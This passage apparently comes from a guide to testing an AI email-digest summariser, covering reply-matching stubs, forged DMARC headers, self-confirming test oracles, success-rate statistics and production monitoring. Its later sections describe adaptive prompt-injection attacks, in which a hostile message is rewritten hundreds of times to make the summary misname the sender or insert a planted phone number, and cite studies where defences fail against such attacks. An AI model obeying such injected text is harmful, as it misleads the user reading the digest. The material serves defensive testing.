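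With one call per message, the stub can also test whether replies are matched to the right messages. It returns a different code word for each message and delays the first reply until after the others. Each code word should still appear beside the marker of the message it was returned for. When several messages share a call, this test can't detect misbinding, because a stub that swaps two valid handles leaves all the markers unchanged.

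The tester adds a forged header to messages B and C, but not to A, which already has a genuine pass. B's header claims a DMARC pass for northfield.example, which code can easily reject because the domain doesn't match B's From address. C's header is a harder test because it claims a pass for acme.example, which matches C's From address.

The tester should send one copy of the message with the forged header through the real mail server, which Kucherawy requires to delete forged headers that carry its own identifier. Another copy should go straight into the stored mailbox, with the forged header below the genuine one, to test what the summariser does if the server fails to delete it. A third version uses an identifier that isn't on the administrator's list, and a fourth puts the header inside an attached email. The summariser should ignore the header in both.

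Reversing the order of messages in the batch should move each marker with its message. In one further test, the stub returns a handle that the program never issued, and in another it returns the same handle twice. In both cases the program should discard the reply and summarise the messages again in separate calls. Every message in the digest should have its marker, even if its summary is missing.

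**Deletion, saving and export.** When B's source record is missing, the program must not guess a marker from the display name or reuse an old one. To test saving, the tester changes B's marker in the saved file to A's and reloads it. The program should look up the source record and restore B's marker. To test export, the tester can export the digest in each format the application offers and compare the markers. *Not as Sweet by Another Name* (2026) applies the same idea to systems in which models process documents: changing only the file format shouldn't change the substance of the output.

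### Tests that cannot fail

A test that gets its expected marker by calling `marker_text`, the same function that the application uses, would miss errors in the templates. If a programmer changed the template for B to "Verified sender", the expected marker would change too, and the test would still pass.

*Oracles That Cannot Fail* (Canedo, 2026) measured the effect of this mistake in an air traffic control simulator. In one test, a planted speed fault made the loop that a waiting aircraft flies 24% too narrow. The test allowed an error of only 6%, but it passed because it calculated the expected width from the same faulty speed. Taking the expected value from published procedure instead caught 8 more of the 46 faults planted in that part of the program. All the measurements come from one system by one author, but the logic applies to any test. The expected markers for A, B and C should therefore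 be fixed text written by hand.

Planting faults is also a good way to check the marker tests. *Etna* (2026), a platform for comparing property-based testing tools, uses faults chosen by hand so that each is known to violate a stated rule. For a digest, a developer could make the program match replies in order of arrival, accept the first "dmarc=pass" in the headers, or print the display name when a record is missing. Each of these faults should make at least one test fail.

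The three fixed messages are still needed alongside random inputs. Canedo cites Ravi and Coblenz's study of 40 Python projects, in which tests detected 1,610 planted faults. Conventional tests found 1,365 of them, and property-based tests found 467. Property-based tests found 96% of the faults they caught within 350 inputs, so a few hundred random texts from the stub are a reasonable start.

Some tests also need the real components. Kohl and colleagues warn that an integration test that mocks every component reveals little about how the components work together. A mock can't show that a mail server has stopped deleting forged headers, or that a narrow phone screen cuts off a domain.

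### Measuring the summaries

Metamorphic tests can also check content. If the tester changes B's invoice from 46,000 to 64,000 euros, the summary should change to match. These tests are less exact, because two differently worded summaries can both be right. Terragni's group ran about 560,000 metamorphic tests on three older language models, and an average of 18% failed. When the researchers examined 937 failures by hand, only about 62% were real errors. The failure rate is therefore more useful for comparing versions than for measuring accuracy. Terragni recommends rerunning the tests whenever the model, the prompt or the setting changes.

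Identical results from repeated runs can give false confidence. In *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, Bounite and Iklassov (2026) repeated attacks on AI agents with every setting fixed and got the same results each time. When they changed only a random seed that affected the order of the agent's tool list, up to 17% of an agent's individual results changed, although its overall attack success rate moved by no more than five percentage points. In another test, seven models judged proposed actions from the same evidence in different orders, and six changed their decision on 17–91% of the actions.

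A tester should therefore vary the order of messages when measuring summaries produced in the same call, and keep the individual results as well as the average. Failed calls should be counted separately, because an empty digest contains no misattributed requests and could be mistaken for a success. Bounite and Iklassov found that when a model server rejected every request, the benchmark reported that no attack had succeeded.

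### What ten or 300 successes show

Suppose that the model summarises ten messages and gets all ten right. The 95% interval for its true success rate runs from about 69% to 100%. A model that was right only 69% of the time would still get ten in a row about once in 40 attempts:

0.69^10 ≈ 0.024

When every trial succeeds, the usual formula for an error bar gives a width of zero, which wrongly implies certainty. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) points out this flaw and recommends Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval instead. For ten successes in ten trials, the Wilson interval is 72–100%. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), 95% Wilson intervals from 15 yes-or-no trials contained the true rate about 96% of the time, while 95% intervals from a common resampling method did so only 69% of the time.

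With 300 independent trials and no failures, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%, because a 1% rate would produce such a run only about 5% of the time:

0.99^300 ≈ 0.049

This calculation sets only an upper limit. The two-sided method used for the ten trials would give 1.2%.

Reliable 50-message digests need a far lower error rate, about one in 5,000, and showing that a model achieves it would take about 15,000 trials without a failure. A practical reason to have code attach the markers is that nobody then has to measure how often a model copies them correctly.

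The trials also have to be independent. Thirty summaries of each of ten emails provide much less information than summaries of 300 different emails, and Gibney's ten runs of one email at temperature 0 were closer to a single trial. Leong's 750 rejected records are different because they tested whether code followed a fixed rule. A tester should report any rate measured on summaries with the model's version, the prompt, the date and the kind of mail, since changing any of these can change the rate.

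### Attackers who adapt

None of these limits applies to an attacker, because he can try many versions of message B and send the one that works, rather than one chosen at random.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve defences against prompt injection and related attacks. Most were originally published with attack success rates near zero, but attacks adapted to each defence raised most of the rates above 90%. Two defences that rely on wording or marking the prompt let through as few as 1% of a benchmark's fixed attacks, but more than 95% of the adapted ones.

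Newer models resist prompt injection better, but how well they resist still depends on the attacker. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), 16 AI agents shared notes while they rewrote an injected instruction. They attacked Gemini 4 Argon in 100 scenarios, with its external defences switched off. Argon resisted all or nearly all attacks when weaker Gemini models ran the agents and had 150 attempts per scenario. When Argon itself ran the agents, the target resisted in 87% of scenarios, and in only 66% when the limit rose to 320 attempts. A tester who saw no successes in 100 scenarios might have put the attack rate below 3%, but the stronger attacker reached 34% with more attempts.

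An adaptive test of the digest would let a strong model rewrite message B, read the summary and try again several hundred times. Code can count an attempt as successful if the summary names Dana as the sender in one of a fixed set of phrases, leaves out the new account or contains a telephone number that the tester planted. Nasr and colleagues found that models used as graders can be fooled, so a person should check a sample of the results. Some attacks on the summary will probably succeed, and the tester should report how many attempts they took. If any attack changes a marker, the developers have a bug to fix before release.

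People should attack the code too. In a selected set of scenarios, Nasr and colleagues' automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while human participants collectively succeeded in every scenario. Human testers should have the source code and control everything a sender can, including the headers, display name and attachments. Their most useful targets are probably the From-line parser and the function that removes look-alike brackets.

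### Signs of failure in operation

Once the application is running, developers can watch for four signs.

| Sign | Possible causes |
|---|---|
| A summary without a source record | a fault in the matching code, or a new feature that bypasses it |
| More rejected handles | a model update, larger batches or hostile text |
| More names that conflict with the record | a model that no longer omits the sender, or a campaign that imitates a colleague |
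| A rising share of items at the lowest level | missing authentication headers, a broken directory lookup, more mail from strangers or over-marking |

A single summary without a source record is enough reason to investigate, because correct code never produces one. The other three happen in normal use, so developers should compare them with the application's past rates. They should also count low-level items by reason. If "no authentication result" suddenly accounts for most of them, the mail server has probably changed. Developers should also check any sudden fall in the low-level share, since someone may have added a false domain to the supplier register.

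To find the cause, developers need a record of what happened to each message. Kohl and colleagues use traces, which log every step of a request under one identifier, in development and in live use. For a digest, a trace could hold the message's identifier, its handle, the hash of its text, the model's version and the exact marker that Priya saw. It doesn't need the body of the message, and storing that would create another copy of private mail.

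A marker that is wrong but plausible may produce none of the four signs. To look for such markers, developers can send copies of A, B and C through the real mail server to a test mailbox every day and compare the displayed markers with the handwritten ones.
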